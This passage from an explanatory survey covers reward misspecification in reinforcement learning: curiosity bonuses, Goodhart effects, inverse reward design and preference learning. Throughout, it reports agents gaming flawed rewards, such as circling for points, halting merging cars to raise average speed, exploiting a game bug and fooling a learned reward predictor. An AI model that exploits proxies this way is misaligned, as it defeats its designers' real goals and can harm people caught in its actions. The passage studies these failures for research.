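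With a fixed bonus for each event, all 20 agents kept repeating the events that earned it, making about 297 pick-ups per game, much like the boat returning to its three targets.

Curiosity can favour useless behaviour even without a special button. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) reports that prediction-error curiosity kept rewarding agents for turning on the spot, which took up more of their time as the environment grew. In the smallest environment, where agents could find the goal without help, curious agents did slightly worse than ordinary ones by the end. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) shows that some bonuses keep rewarding an agent for watching a random display after it has nothing left to learn, as with the noisy television.

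Researchers can make such bonuses safer by converting them to a potential-based form. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) does this for arbitrary bonuses in games that end, so that adding them to the task reward leaves the best policies unchanged. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) extends the idea to potentials that depend on the information the agent has. But these guarantees apply only when there is a task reward, and training without a score has no task reward. If every action earns zero, all policies are equally good, and a bonus that preserves their ranking cannot make exploring better than standing still. A bonus that teaches an agent to explore without a task reward must therefore favour some behaviour, and the designer has to choose which.

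### A late reward can still be wrong

Choosing the reward after training gives the designer more information but does not guarantee that the reward will be right. The optimality theorem for the forward-backward representation covers any bounded reward, including one that misrepresents the designer's goal. If researchers gave a perfectly trained model the CoastRunners points as its reward, it would circle the lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race, without any further training.

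*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies rewards that correlate with the designer's true objective but do not match it. Its title refers to the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Across a wide range of environments and pairs of rewards, the paper found a high probability that pursuing such a reward too far would eventually harm the true objective. These results do not depend on whether the agent first trained without a score.

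Even if the designer specifies the correct reward after training, the agent may lack a policy for it because, as *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) notes, a task vector of limited length must lump some rewards together. Inferring the reward from a few labelled states adds another source of error.

A more capable agent may be better at exploiting a wrong reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the size of the network and sometimes the length of training, the precision of actions or the quality of observations. With five of the nine rewards, the true reward fell as agents became more capable, and in four cases it fell suddenly.

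In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The aim was to shorten journeys, but the reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars before the junction, so the more numerous cars on the highway could keep moving. This raised the average speed but left the people in the stopped cars stuck.

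Riverraid was an exception. Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for surviving without shooting, then measured its ordinary score. Larger networks shot less but scored more, because they flew better and passed more checkpoints. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that kept the plane safe by holding it motionless at the start.

None of these experiments varied how well an agent had learned to explore, so they support the concern about capable explorers only by analogy. In CoastRunners, a good explorer would probably find both the lagoon and the finish line sooner. If the lagoon gave more points, the agent would end up there, whereas a weaker explorer might miss the lagoon and finish the race.

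Finding the intended goal early does not necessarily prevent exploitation. In one of Metoyer's setups, agents repeatedly dropped and picked up the key to relieve a need. Metoyer suspected that this habit formed before the agents found the goal, so he started some agents in the goal's room early in training. Ten of those 20 agents still developed the habit, compared with nine of 20 without the early start.

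### Treating the written reward as evidence

One response is to stop treating the designer's reward as the final word. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, have the agent ask which true rewards would have led a reasonably competent designer to write this one. They assume that the designer chose it because it produced good behaviour in the environments she had in mind. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the probability of writing weights $\tilde w$ when the true weights are $w^*$ is

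$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi\right)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the list of feature totals an agent is expected to collect in the training environment when it pursues the written reward. A larger $\beta$ means more confidence in the designer. The agent combines this formula with its initial assumptions to estimate how likely each possible true reward is.

Suppose a designer trains a robot on maps with grass and dirt and does not think of lava. The robot would have behaved the same on those maps whatever weight she gave lava, so the written reward contains no information about how lava should be weighted. Weights of −10, 0 and 10 are equally plausible. On a new map, a short route crosses one square of lava and is otherwise worth 8, while a longer route avoids lava and is worth 6. An agent that maximises the average over the three weights takes the short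 route, which is still worth 8 on average. An agent that maximises the worst case takes the long route, because the short one could be worth −2.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world that had no lava in training and 5% lava in the test. Agents that inferred the reward and planned for the worst case entered lava less often than agents that took the written reward literally. In a harder version, the agent received 50 measurements per square and had no lava detector. The method still worked when the reward depended directly on the measurements, but it worked poorly when a classifier had first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target.

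The method would probably not have fixed CoastRunners. It assumes that the written reward works well in the training environment, and the lagoon was part of the game that OpenAI trained on. An agent that trusted the designer would infer from the score that she wanted it to go in circles. The method is better suited to a reward that worked on one course and fails on another. It also doesn't address the problem in CoinRun, where the designer wrote the right reward and the network learned something else.

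Planning for the worst also conflicts with exploration. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that plans this way avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, and would pass up an unexpected pot of gold. This could cancel much of the benefit of having learned to explore.

Inverse reward design is also slow in complex environments, because it has to solve a planning problem repeatedly to compare possible rewards. Training without a score could speed up part of this if the agent learns successor features, which let it evaluate a stored policy under many sets of weights with simple arithmetic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not try this combination, and it would still fail if the features left out what the designer cared about.

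Later work gives the agent more evidence about the true reward. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method searches for a true reward that would explain them all. This was easier for the designer and produced better results than writing a single reward for all the environments. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also allows true rewards that are not a weighted sum of known features, although the reward the designer writes still is.

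### Learning the reward from people

Designers can also avoid writing a reward by letting people judge what the agent does. In preference-based learning, a person chooses between examples of the agent's behaviour, and a network learns a reward function consistent with those choices. The agent then trains on that reward.

Specifying the reward late has its most direct experimental support in learning from human preferences. In *PEBBLE* (2021), agents first explored without a reward, which gave people more varied behaviours to compare. If every example shows a robot lying on the floor, a preference between two of them conveys little about how it should walk. PEBBLE needed less feedback than earlier methods and outperformed them on simulated walking and object-handling tasks. Some of the improvement came from reusing old experience, which the method relabels whenever its estimate of the reward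 changes.

A learned reward can still be wrong. Pan and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues on the Atari games Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which agents trained on a fixed reward predictor eventually got high predicted scores but low real ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that early in training, a higher predicted reward usually means better behaviour. Later, the agent moves into situations unlike those the predictor was trained on, where superficial features can dominate the predictor's estimates. An agent that explores widely before people give feedback might leave fewer situations unfamiliar to the predictor, but PEBBLE's results do not establish this.

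After the boat race, OpenAI also suggested that an agent could learn from many similar games what players are usually supposed to do. An agent that had learned from other racing games that the aim is to finish could apply this to CoastRunners despite its misleading score. It would then be transferring an idea of the goal as well as skills or habits. OpenAI warned, however, that an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving it as a minor mistake even where the consequences were much worse.
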